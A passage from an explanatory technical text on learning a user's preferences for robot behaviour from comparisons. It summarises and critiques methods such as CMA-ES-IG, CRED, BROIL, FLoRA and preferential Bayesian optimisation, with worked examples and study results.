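4. Update the belief about the weights with Bayes' rule and the Plackett-Luce model.
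5. Move and reshape the bell curve with the usual CMA-ES rules, then return to step 1.

The "IG" in the name stands for information gain, but the algorithm never calculates it. Instead, it uses clustering to make the trajectories easier to tell apart. The choice of the next question isn't Bayesian, because it depends only on the CMA-ES curve and not on the belief about the weights. The program learns that belief by Bayesian inference and uses it to estimate the user's reward and predict their favourite trajectory.

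### Simulations and a study with CMA-ES-IG

In the first simulation, 100 simulated users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table gives the average alignment over the session. Alignment is 1 when the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
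| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain was significantly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG with four and eight features, but significantly less accurate with 16 and 32. The drop might come from the score itself or from the difficulty of searching for a good question among so many features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The search was slow with 32 features, where information gain took about 6.3 seconds to produce a question and CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds.

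The quality of the trajectories shown differed much more between methods. With four features, their average reward was 0.82 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.74 for CMA-ES and 0.00 for information gain. Information gain averaged zero for every number of features tested, as expected from the geometry.

The researchers repeated the comparison on four simulated design problems with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, choosing a robot's face and choosing its voice. Information gain again learned the weights best on all four, though usually by a small margin, while CMA-ES-IG showed the best trajectories. The paper concludes that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse in accuracy. This is doubtful for the voice task, where the alignments differ by 0.05 in the main results (0.80 and 0.85) but by 0.01 in the appendix (0.93 and 0.94).

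Fourteen people, aged 19 to 32, then tried all three methods on two real robots. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made gestures meant to look happy, sad or angry. In each round they ranked three movements, and they could save a favourite for reference. Because the group was small, the researchers pooled the handover and gesture results.

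| Average score, higher is better | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Ease of use | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall preference, from 0 to 2 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

People felt that the robot adapted significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with either of the other methods, and they significantly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. They found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. This fits the explanation that information gain produces clear questions but little visible progress. Participants ranked information gain last on average, even though they could press a button at any time to see the robot's predicted best movement and so check what it had learned.

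The study measured impressions of the teaching process, not the quality of the final behaviour. For a robot with a few features, the simulations suggest that information gain would give a slightly more accurate reward, while people would be happier with CMA-ES-IG. A designer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy if users would otherwise lose patience and stop answering. Another option, which the study didn't test, would be to use information gain and automatically show the current best trajectory after every answer.

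### Designing the scene as well as the trajectories

Sometimes no pair of trajectories can distinguish between two possible preferences. If the laptop and the person are side by side at one end of the table, every route that keeps the mug away from one also keeps it away from the other, so the user's answers can't show which matters more. If the program could move the laptop to the other end, a single comparison might be enough to tell.

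Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let the program make this kind of change in simulation. Their method has an inner search for trajectories and an outer search for scenes. The inner search works as follows:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the belief.
2. Keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. For each one, compute the best trajectory for a user with those weights.
4. Calculate the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and return the best pair.

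The researchers call this counterfactual reasoning because it involves working out how the robot would behave if a particular set of weights were correct. It resembles Thompson sampling, in which a robot acts on one set of weights drawn from its belief. Each trajectory is the best one for some plausible user, so the person answering doesn't have to compare aimless movements.

The outer search looks for the scene in which the inner search finds the most informative pair. Each trial is slow because it involves planning several trajectories, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the information gains it has found so far and tries the scene with the highest value of

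predicted gain + κ × uncertainty of the prediction

A larger κ makes the program try more unfamiliar scenes. After a fixed number of trials, the user sees the best pair in the best scene.

The researchers tested CRED on landing a spacecraft in different winds, carrying coffee over a table with movable objects, and delivering food along streets with different surfaces. For each task, they simulated ten users with varied preferences. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards, and CRED finished with 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. It passed 0.95 within four questions in the landing task and ten in the coffee task. A method that varied the behaviour around a single best guess of the reward levelled off at about 0.6.

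Removing either the counterfactual trajectories or the scene design made CRED perform worse, so both contributed. Choosing scenes carefully also worked better than choosing the same number at random, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random scenes did about as well. These trajectories didn't have to reach the customer, so they could cover a wider range of features, but they would be odd to show a person.

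Twenty-five people then tried CRED, the single-guess method, and random trajectories in random scenes, answering six questions per task. The researchers told them to prefer trajectories where the coffee didn't pass over electronics and the delivery robot avoided asphalt.

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Single best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
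| Correlation with the assigned reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of comparison, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly more accurate in every case except against random trajectories and scenes on the coffee task. People also found its questions easier to compare and less demanding. However, they judged arrows drawn on a picture of the scene rather than a moving robot. None of the three conditions used information gain in a fixed scene, so the study doesn't show how much the scene design helped real users.

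CRED is slow because it repeats the whole trajectory search for every scene it considers. It also requires a simulator whose scenes it can rearrange, and a reward that carries over from the imagined scene to the real one. If a user minds coffee near a laptop only when the laptop is theirs and on their own desk, their answers about an imaginary table may not transfer.

### Asking several questions at once

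Choosing each question takes time, and several people who trained the Fetch arm with a demonstration and comparisons complained about the wait. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) address this in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* by choosing a batch of questions together, so the user can answer the whole batch without waiting between questions. Their approximations keep the time per question short while still limiting the number of questions.

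However, the program can't adapt within a batch. In the three-user example, the first answer made (3, −1) a better question than (2, −2), but a program that had already chosen its next five questions couldn't have switched. Larger batches reduce waiting but increase the number of questions the program chooses with an outdated belief.

The questions in a batch also have to differ. If the program took the five highest-scoring questions, they would probably be slight variations on the same pair. Computing the information gain of the batch as a whole doesn't fully solve this. Before the person has answered any questions, asking (2, −2) twice has a joint information gain of 0.53 bits, slightly more than the 0.51 bits for asking (2, −2) and (3, −1), because the model treats a second answer to the same question as new evidence.

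A batch method can select for variety directly. Bıyık's thesis includes one that uses determinantal point processes, which pick random sets in which similar items rarely appear together. The items can also be weighted by how informative they are, so that a set is more likely when its questions are both informative and different from one another.

### Learning only what the robot needs

Information gain about the weights counts every distinction between users, including those that make no difference to what the robot will do. If the arm only ever has to choose between routes A and B from the worked example, the program only has to determine whether the user is the speed-only one, who prefers A, because the balanced and clearance-only users both prefer B.

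Suppose one question would show without error whether the user is speed-only, and another would show without error whether the user is clearance-only. Each has an information gain of 0.92 bits about the weights, so the program gives both the same score. To score them by their information about the better route, the program can use the same formula with "A is better" and "B is better" in place of the weights. The first question still gains 0.92 bits and fully determines which route is better. The second gains only 0.25 bits, because two times out of three its answer does not distinguish a speed-only user from a balanced one.

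The same substitution works for other targets, such as the user's ranking of a set of trajectories. Regret is another possibility, which Tung and colleagues mention as the basis of an earlier method. It measures how much reward the robot would lose by acting on the wrong weights, so the program ignores mistakes that would make almost no difference to the user.

Learning only the best behaviour saves questions only if the designer knows what the robot will have to do. If the same arm later has to choose among ten routes in a different kitchen, the difference between the balanced and clearance-only users may matter. Learning the weights is therefore safer for a robot that will face many tasks, while learning only the best behaviour makes more sense for one that repeats a single task.

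### When to stop asking

Because each question takes up some of the user's time, Bıyık and colleagues give it a cost in bits and subtract that from its information gain. The program stops when every available question's cost exceeds its gain. At a cost of 0.1 bits per question, the question (2, −2) would have a net value of 0.22 bits at the start, while (0.2, −0.2) would have about −0.1 bits and wouldn't be worth asking.

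The cost can vary between questions. One experiment used a lower cost when one feature differed much more than the others, since such a question may be easier to understand. The cost was a constant minus the largest absolute feature difference plus the second largest. A question with feature differences of (3, −1) therefore has a cost 2 lower than one with (2, −2), where both features change by the same amount and the user has to trade one against the other.

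To set the fixed cost, the researchers ran 100 simulated users and found where learning levelled off for each one. On 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped asking questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest, both with this formula and with a constant cost per question. The new users had the same kinds of preferences as the first 100, so the test doesn't show how well the rule would suit a person with unusual preferences.

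The paper presents the rule as optimal, but its proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed number of further questions. A program that can decide again after each answer can sometimes do better. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the user being careful rather than hurried, the two types of user give opposite answers with 90% reliability, and each question carries a penalty of 0.12 bits. The next question has an expected gain of only 0.115 bits, so under the rule the program stops. But a surprising answer, which has a 14% chance, would lower the probability that the user is careful to 68% and raise the expected gain from a second question to 0.47 bits. Asking once, and then again only after a surprising answer, would therefore give an average net gain of about 0.04 bits. This gain is small, but it means that one more question may be worthwhile when the program is close to the stopping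 threshold.

A designer has no obvious way to set the cost, which requires deciding how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, and bits don't measure how much better the robot will behave. The rule also counts only uncertainty that the model can represent, so the program may stop while the user is still unhappy about something that no feature measures. CMA-ES-IG lets the user decide when to stop. That seems reasonable when each round shows behaviour close to the current best, because the user can then see whether more answers are likely to help.

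## Turning the belief into changed behaviour

A new belief affects the user only once the program uses it to choose how the robot moves. The designer has to decide how the program should act while it is still unsure what the user wants. The designer also has to decide how the program should change the policy, which could mean looking up a stored trajectory or retraining a neural network.

### Acting on an uncertain belief

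After the user in the worked example chose route B, the belief was 0.075 for the speed-only user, 0.374 for the balanced user and 0.551 for the clearance-only user. Suppose the arm can carry the mug in three ways, with the speed and clearance values shown in brackets.

| Behaviour | Reward, speed-only user | Reward, balanced user | Reward, clearance-only user | Average over the belief | Worst case |
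|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (3, 0) | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Balanced (1.8, 2.2) | 1.80 | 2.84 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| Careful (0, 3) | 0 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 0 |

A program that maximises the average reward picks the careful behaviour. With a linear reward, it can find that behaviour without scoring every candidate user, because a behaviour's average reward equals its reward under the average weights, here (0.30, 0.85). The width of the belief therefore has no effect on the choice, and a program certain of those weights would choose the same behaviour.

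Thompson sampling draws one candidate user at random from the belief and runs the behaviour that user would like most. The arm would be fast in 7.5% of runs, balanced in 37.4% and careful in 55.1%. The average reward would be 2.38, which is 0.18 less than if the arm were always careful. Sampling is useful for trying behaviours that might turn out better, despite the lower reward, so it only makes sense while the user is still giving feedback. After that, the arm would still occasionally rush past the laptop, and the user would see no reason for it.

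A program that guards against the worst case picks the balanced behaviour, which scores at least 1.80 whoever the user is. This rule ignores the probabilities, so it would make the same choice even if the speed-only user had a probability of one in a million.

The worst case also depends on a constant in each user's rewards that comparisons can't determine. If we add 10 to every reward of the speed-only user, the careful behaviour's worst case becomes 2.40 and the balanced behaviour's becomes 2.20, so the program switches to the careful behaviour without any new evidence. The constant raises all three averages equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. A designer can avoid the problem by measuring how far each behaviour falls short of each user's favourite. The largest shortfall is 3.00 for both the fast and careful behaviours and 1.20 for the balanced one, and adding a constant doesn't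 change these figures.

### What another answer is worth

If the program could identify the user with certainty, it could always choose that user's favourite behaviour. The average reward would then be 0.075 × 3 + 0.374 × 2.84 + 0.551 × 3, or 2.94. This is 0.39 more than the careful behaviour now averages, so no series of questions can raise the average reward by more than 0.39 per run.

The same method gives the value of a single question. Suppose the program next asks about the comparison with a feature difference of (3, −1). If the user chooses the faster route, which has a probability of 0.49, the balanced behaviour becomes the best choice and earns 2.50 on average. Otherwise the careful behaviour stays best and earns 2.86. The average over the two answers is 2.68, so the question is worth 0.13 per run. Another comparison with a difference of (2, −2) would also be worth 0.13, although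 its information gain is 0.16 bits instead of 0.20. On its own, a comparison with a difference of (0.2, −0.2) is worth nothing, because the program would choose the careful behaviour after either answer.

This gives the designer a better basis for deciding when to stop asking questions than a threshold in bits. A question worth 0.13 units of reward per delivery is worth about 13 over 100 deliveries, so the designer can justify many more questions for an arm that will do the same job for months than for one that will do it once. The designer still has to decide how much reward a minute of the user's time is worth. The calculation also assumes that the real user is one of the three candidates and that the arm has only three possible motions. If either assumption is wrong, another question could be worth more than 0.39.

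### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use Thompson sampling to choose the comparisons as well as the behaviour. Their program doesn't know in advance how the environment responds to the robot's actions, so it keeps one belief about that and another about the reward:

1. Draw one possible environment and one possible reward function from the two beliefs.
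2. Compute the best policy for that draw with value iteration, which works out the best action in every state by reasoning backwards from later rewards.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with fresh draws to get a second policy.
4. Run both policies once and ask the user which trajectory they prefer.
5. Update both beliefs and return to step 1.

The reward has a separate unknown value for each combination of state and action, and the features of a trajectory are the number of times it visits each combination. The program therefore has to work out which of many actions made the user prefer one trajectory. In the version with a mathematical guarantee, it uses Bayesian linear regression. It codes each answer as y = ½ or −½, writes x for the difference in features, and estimates the rewards as

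r = M⁻¹ × (sum of y × x), where M = cI + (sum of x xᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and c is a constant that keeps the estimates small when there are few answers. The program draws samples from a bell curve centred on r, with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹. Suppose there are only two unknown rewards, c = 1, and the first comparison has x = (2, −2) and y = −½. The estimates are then −0.11 and 0.11. Apart from the overall scaling of the covariance, the answer reduces the variance of the difference between the two rewards to a ninth of its previous value. It doesn't reduce the variance of their sum, because the comparison gave no information about the sum.

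As the beliefs narrow, the two draws become more alike and both trajectories approach the best one. The user sees the robot improve, but many late comparisons provide little information. Even after one answer in the worked example, two independent draws would pick the same user 45% of the time, making the arm perform the same behaviour twice.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of choosing the optimal policy approaches 1. They measure performance by regret, here the total reward lost over all the trajectories shown, compared with always using the best policy. In the long run, over T steps, the expected regret grows no faster than

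S × √(2 A T log A)

where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For a task with six states and two actions, this is about 10√T. Regret that grows with the square root of T means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't cover a session of 30 questions. It assumes that the probability of an answer rises linearly with the reward difference, which isn't the case in the Bradley-Terry model. It also requires a finite set of states, and an arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint already has ten million.

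The tests were all simulations of small tasks, such as a six-state river and an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 100 runs of each method, Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier preference-based method that explored by taking random actions. It performed nearly as well as a sampling method that received the numerical rewards directly. Replacing the linear regression with a Gaussian process often worked best, although the proof doesn't cover that version.

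### PSPL: exploring for the best final policy

Regret over the whole session matters if the robot is doing useful work while it learns, but only the final policy matters if the user has set aside ten minutes to teach it. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second case with PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning) and measures simple regret, which is how much less reward the final policy gets than the best one.

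PSPL first forms its beliefs about the reward and the environment from stored comparisons. It then draws two policies for each question, much as Dueling Posterior Sampling does. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

PSPL is inspired by top-two sampling. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) describes a version that, with a fixed probability, tries the option most likely to be best and otherwise tries the strongest alternative. PSPL's two draws are independent, so its published steps don't require the two policies to differ.

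Returning the policy for the most probable reward ignores the rest of the belief. This does little harm if the belief is a symmetrical bell curve over linear weights, because the most probable weights are then also the average weights. It can matter when the user may be one of two distinct types, like the careful and hurried users in the first mug example.

For a fixed set of stored comparisons, the bound on simple regret shrinks roughly as √(S²AH³/K), where K is the number of new comparisons and H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Quadrupling the number of new comparisons therefore roughly halves the bound. The bound also falls exponentially with the number of stored comparisons if the person who gave them was reliable.

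That second claim looks too strong, because the formula has no term for how much of the task the stored comparisons cover. For a task with 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, 200 comparisons from a nearly perfect judge would bring the bound close to zero after one new question. The 400 trajectories in those comparisons could include at most 40,000 of the million combinations of state, action and step, so in general they couldn't identify the best action everywhere.

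The exact update is hard to compute, so the practical version refits the model to randomly altered data. It keeps each new answer with probability 0.75 and each stored answer with probability 0.6, shifts the prior at random, and treats the best fit as one draw from the posterior. Agnihotri and colleagues report lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling in the river and hill-climbing simulations. They also report better results on an image-generation task, but they didn't test the method on a robot.

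### Guarding against bad cases without assuming the worst

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that optimising for the worst possible reward can make a robot absurdly cautious, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, instead maximises

λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average reward over the worst part of the belief, for example the worst 10%. The lower bounds on policy performance described earlier only mark where that worst part begins, while CVaR also depends on how low the rewards fall within it. The setting λ ranges from 0 for a fully cautious robot to 1 for one that considers only the average.

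In the worked example, the worst 10% for the careful behaviour consists of the 7.5% chance of a speed-only user, who gives it a reward of 0, and 2.5% from the balanced user, who gives it 2.40. Its CVaR is therefore 0.61, compared with 1.90 for the balanced behaviour. The careful behaviour's advantage on average is only 0.14, which even slight caution outweighs, so if the program has to select a single behaviour, it selects careful only when λ is above about 0.90.

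BROIL can also mix behaviours at random. Using the fast behaviour 12% of the time and the balanced one otherwise would raise the lowest average reward among the three users from 1.80 to 1.94. This improves the average over many runs, but a user who dislikes the fast behaviour would still see it about one time in eight.

Another version of BROIL measures reward relative to a baseline, such as a demonstration. For a robot that already works, the natural baseline is its current policy. If the arm uses the balanced behaviour, switching to the careful one would gain 0.14 on average but lose an average of 1.45 in the worst 10% of cases. A cautious designer would therefore ask another preference question before changing the policy. Comparing against a baseline also removes the arbitrary constants that can distort the worst case.

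When the states and actions are finite in number and the effects of actions on the state are known, BROIL can find the best policy with linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Their first case study was a factory machine that could need expensive repairs, with a small chance that neglecting it would be very costly. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced parts, while the policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced them at the middle stages of ageing and always at the last. Policies for values in between had slightly lower average reward but did much better in the bad cases.

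In the second example, a demonstration on a grid avoided red cells but did not show how bad they were. The baseline version also avoided red when λ was low. The version without a baseline cut through one red cell, because a longer path over white cells might be penalised too. Two cautious objectives can therefore produce opposite behaviour, so the designer has to decide which kind of loss to guard against.

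The beliefs in these studies came from a prior or a demonstration, but the optimisation works with any belief the program can sample from, including one learned from comparisons. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and environments the program doesn't know in advance, by adjusting the policy in small steps. Neither version guarantees safety, because caution within a belief doesn't protect the user if the belief excludes their actual preferences.

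### Selecting, replanning and retraining

The quickest way to change the behaviour is to select from stored trajectories. Scoring 1,000 of them with a linear reward takes a fraction of a second, so the arm can respond after every answer. But this method can't produce a motion that isn't in the collection, and a stored motion may no longer be safe if someone has moved the laptop.

Replanning computes a new trajectory or policy for the current scene, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does with value iteration. Replanning requires a model of the robot and its surroundings accurate enough to plan with. Retraining a neural network through reinforcement learning can handle camera images and complicated movements, but it often takes millions of training steps (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2020, *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*).

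Averaging a linear reward over the belief requires computing one new policy, while Thompson sampling requires two for every question. Sampling is therefore practical when planning takes a second but not when each policy takes a day to train.

### A policy with adjustable preferences

Choi and colleagues avoid retraining by training one policy in advance to behave in many ways. The policy drives a wheeled robot and takes seven preference settings as extra inputs. Three set the penalty for collisions and emergency stops, the smallest acceptable time to collision with another moving robot or person, and the penalty for going below that time. The other four limit the robot's speed and acceleration when driving and turning.

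During training, ten simulated robots shared each maze, and each received random settings at the start of an episode. The network learned to drive under any combination within the chosen ranges. After training, changing how the robot drove only required changing seven numbers.

The researchers compared the adjustable policy with nine others, each trained for the same length of time on one fixed group of settings. Across three environments, the adjustable policy scored higher in 12 of 27 comparisons. It therefore lost little performance overall, though the gap was large in some cases.

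To find good settings, the program fitted a Bayesian neural network, which keeps distributions over its parameters, to people's comparisons. It used the network to estimate how much people would like each group of settings and how uncertain that estimate was. In each comparison, one trajectory came from the ten groups with the highest estimates. The other came from the ten with the highest sum of estimate and standard deviation, so the program also tested promising but unfamiliar settings.

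Five people, three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers, judged how a simulated robot delivered drinks in a café. They first agreed that they wanted a robot that moved at walking pace, kept its distance and didn't turn too often. They then answered 100 comparisons in total, with numbers on the screen to help them judge speed and distance. In 30 further comparisons, they preferred the chosen settings to random ones 27 times. They did so in 28 of 30 comparisons when they watched videos of a real robot in a real café, without the numbers.

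The real-world result shows that the settings carried over from simulation. But random settings were a weak baseline, and the study didn't compare the result with settings an engineer had chosen by hand. It also pooled the answers of people who had already agreed on their goals, so it doesn't show whether the method can satisfy users who disagree. A user who wants something outside the seven settings, such as a robot that always passes on the right, would need a new policy.

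### When new preferences overwrite the task

Retraining can also damage what the robot already does well. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with a simulated arm that had learned to close a drawer, then used 200 computer-generated comparisons to teach it to approach from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole reward network to fit the new answers, the network gave a high reward only to a narrow range of situations. The arm learned to stay on the right but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

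Fine-tuning meant to change a robot's approach to a task can also change the value of finishing the task. Comparisons make this likely, because the value of closing a drawer, for example, cancels out when both trajectories close it. A Bayesian method with the original reward as its prior would keep the old weight on closing the drawer unless new answers contradicted it, but fine-tuning has no such prior.

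FLoRA freezes the original reward network and trains a small addition. If W is the table of parameters in one layer and x is its input, the new output is

W x + B A x

where A and B are two much smaller tables. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged before the first new answer. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 parameters. With the size Marta and colleagues chose, A and B have 8,192 between them. PreferenceEKF similarly limits how many directions the reward can change in, but it keeps a belief about those directions, while FLoRA learns a single best fit.

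The experiments covered six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of feedback, with results averaged over five runs. FLoRA kept a higher score on the original task than ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 cases. It matched the new preference better in eight of them and worse in the other four. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, for example, FLoRA scored 3,576 on the original reward and fine-tuning scored 2,971, but fine-tuning was much closer to the requested style. With 400 comparisons, FLoRA was better on both measures.

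A four-legged robot also learned to follow a person while staying on one side. The table compares FLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning and SURF, a method that creates extra training examples from the same answers.

| Result over 20 runs | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the original task | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Nearly collided | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average final distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

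SURF completed the task more often than FLoRA, whose advantage came from fewer near-collisions and a better final position. On a real drawer, FLoRA pushed farther and more slowly than the other methods, as intended, but no method closed the drawer. A program answered the preference comparisons on both robots. The researchers say they saw no difference when they answered the comparisons themselves, but they didn't test the method with independent users.

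Another safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure of this change is KL divergence, which grows as two probability distributions become less alike. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by exp(reward / κ), where κ is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the arm originally chooses the fast, balanced and careful behaviours with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and we use the average rewards from the first table. With κ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15. With κ = 0.25, they are 0.01, 0.63 and 0.37. The careful behaviour has the highest average reward, but the balanced one is still more likely because the original policy chose it more often. A behaviour that the original policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever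 its reward.

*FDPP* (2025) shows the effect of this penalty on a policy that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A heavy penalty left the policy almost unchanged, while a light one could make it worse at the task because training followed the new reward too closely. That reward didn't include the original goal, so only the penalty kept the policy working towards it.

### Steering large robot policies

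Engineers now start many robot projects from a large network trained on a wide range of tasks. Retraining all of it for one user takes a lot of compute and could damage its other skills. Two methods from 2026 adapt such networks using human feedback, but neither keeps a posterior over what the user wants.

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large policy frozen and steers it as it runs. The policy produces a short series of actions by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in many small steps. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the program pairs the first ten human actions with ten that the policy would have produced from the same situation, treats the human ones as better, and repeats this throughout the correction. A smaller network learns a score from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. At each of the policy's small steps, the program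 also adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises the score.

The team tested this on a real arm that inserted four kinds of plug, with 50 recorded episodes of human correction per task. The frozen policy succeeded in 138 of 200 trials (69%), the policy fine-tuned in full on the human actions in 169 (84.5%), and PreferenceFlow in 181 (90.5%). PreferenceFlow's 12 extra successes over fine-tuning are promising, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain them.

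PreferenceFlow keeps no belief, so it relies on two training penalties to prevent harmful steering. One discourages very strong nudges, and the other discourages any nudge near actions from expert demonstrations. Both reduce the risk from a wrong score, but neither measures how much evidence supports the score. In a situation unlike any demonstration, the network can still confidently push the arm in the wrong direction. The test was whether the plug went in, which is a different problem from choosing between two successful ways to insert it.

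The setting in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the mug problem. People watch two complete trajectories, name the qualities they want to judge, such as speed or carefulness, and say which trajectory is better on each. A single reward network takes the name of the quality as an input, so it can connect related words such as "fast" and "efficient".

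Torne and colleagues then train a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour when given the scores that behaviour earned. A user can then ask for high scores on the qualities they care about, much as Choi and colleagues' robot accepts its seven settings. Across four real and two simulated tasks, including folding shorts, putting toast on a plate and setting a table, Torne and colleagues report an improvement of 38 percentage points over methods that learned from success labels or from one overall preference.

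Separate judgements make each answer much more informative. A user who says that the detour is more careful but slower doesn't have to decide which matters more, and the program doesn't have to infer the reason for an overall choice. The user still has to make that trade-off when setting the target scores. If they ask for a combination of speed and care that no recorded trajectory achieved, the policy may not have learned how to respond.

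The reward network also gives a score without showing how well the data support it. Its scores don't distinguish a quality that people judged hundreds of times from one that a single person mentioned twice, so the program has no principled way to decide when to ask more questions or act cautiously. A designer could represent some of this uncertainty by keeping a small Bayesian belief about how much one user values each named quality, and learning those few weights from comparisons. The belief would set target scores for the large policy, which would supply the range of behaviour. This approach would still treat the network's scores as exact, so errors in them would go unnoticed.

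## Tuning controller settings directly: exoskeletons and walking robots

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to support their movement. The wearer can usually tell whether one way of walking feels better than another, but may not be able to say why. A designer writing a reward function would have to guess which forces, angles or timings cause that feeling. The program can instead model how much the wearer likes each combination of controller settings, such as step length or the strength of a push at the ankle. The combination with the highest estimate fully specifies a behaviour, so the program doesn't have to plan a trajectory or retrain a policy.

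Tuning settings directly works best when the controller can already do the task and has only a few settings to adjust, as with Choi and colleagues' delivery robot, which has seven settings. It suits the mug-carrying arm less well because the arm needs a new path whenever someone moves the laptop.

### A posterior over policies

Wilson and colleagues put the posterior on the policy itself. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. If θ is the policy's list of parameters, then

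P(A over B) = Φ((d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / s)

Here d(A, θ) is the average distance between trajectory A and the trajectories that policy θ would produce, and s is the standard deviation of the expert's error. The distance between two trajectories is the sum of their differences in state and action at every step.

Suppose the only parameter is an arm's speed, and the target speed is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres per second with equal probability. The expert watches ten steps at 0.35 (A) and ten at 0.5 (B). If we count only differences in speed and set s to 1, the chances of the expert choosing A are 0.93, 0.69 and 0.07 for the three targets. If the expert chooses A, the posterior probabilities of the targets are 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04.

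Real policies had up to 100 parameters, so Wilson and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with hybrid Monte Carlo, which resembles Metropolis-Hastings but uses the slope of the posterior to propose moves towards more probable policies. The program then used the most probable sampled policy.

The experiments tested two ways to select comparisons. In query by disagreement, the program draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior, and asks about them if their trajectories differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise it tries another starting state. In expected belief change, the program generates many such pairs, calculates how much each answer would change the posterior, and asks about the pair with the largest average change. Expected belief change did slightly better on three of the four benchmarks but took about ten times as much computation.

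The benchmarks were swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and balancing a bicycle. The program learned the target policy in all four, even from random comparisons. For the car, it needed more than 500 random comparisons to match the result of 50 chosen by expected belief change, because many different parameters produced nearly identical driving. The handstand took only about 25 random comparisons, which left little room for improvement. Random comparisons also did well for the bicycle, because every trajectory started close to balance, where bad policies were easy to recognise.

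The expert in these tests was a program that had access to the target policy and answered according to the same model the learner assumed. A person may not have a single target in mind. If a user is happy for the arm to pass on either side of the laptop, this model still treats one side as the target and counts a good path on the other side as a large error.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

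Preferential Bayesian optimisation doesn't assume a target policy. It estimates how much the user likes each combination of settings, a quantity that papers usually call utility, and looks for the highest value:

1. Start with a Gaussian process over the settings, so that the program expects similar settings to feel similar.
2. Let the wearer try one setting and then another, and ask which felt better.
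3. Update the estimates with Bayes' rule, usually through the Laplace approximation.
4. Use a selection rule to pick the next setting, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the setting with the highest expected liking.

For example, suppose a wearer tries step lengths of 10 cm and then 14 cm, and says 14 cm felt better. Before the answer, our estimate of how much the wearer likes each step length has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two lengths is exp(−½ × (difference / 4 cm)²), and each judgement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With only one answer, we can calculate the new means and standard deviations exactly.

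| Step length | Expected liking | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| 14 cm | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 18 cm | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 22 cm | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The highest value in the table is at 18 cm, a step length the wearer hasn't tried. The answer suggests that the wearer prefers longer steps, and the Gaussian process extends that trend a short way past the tested lengths. By 22 cm, the estimate is close to zero again.

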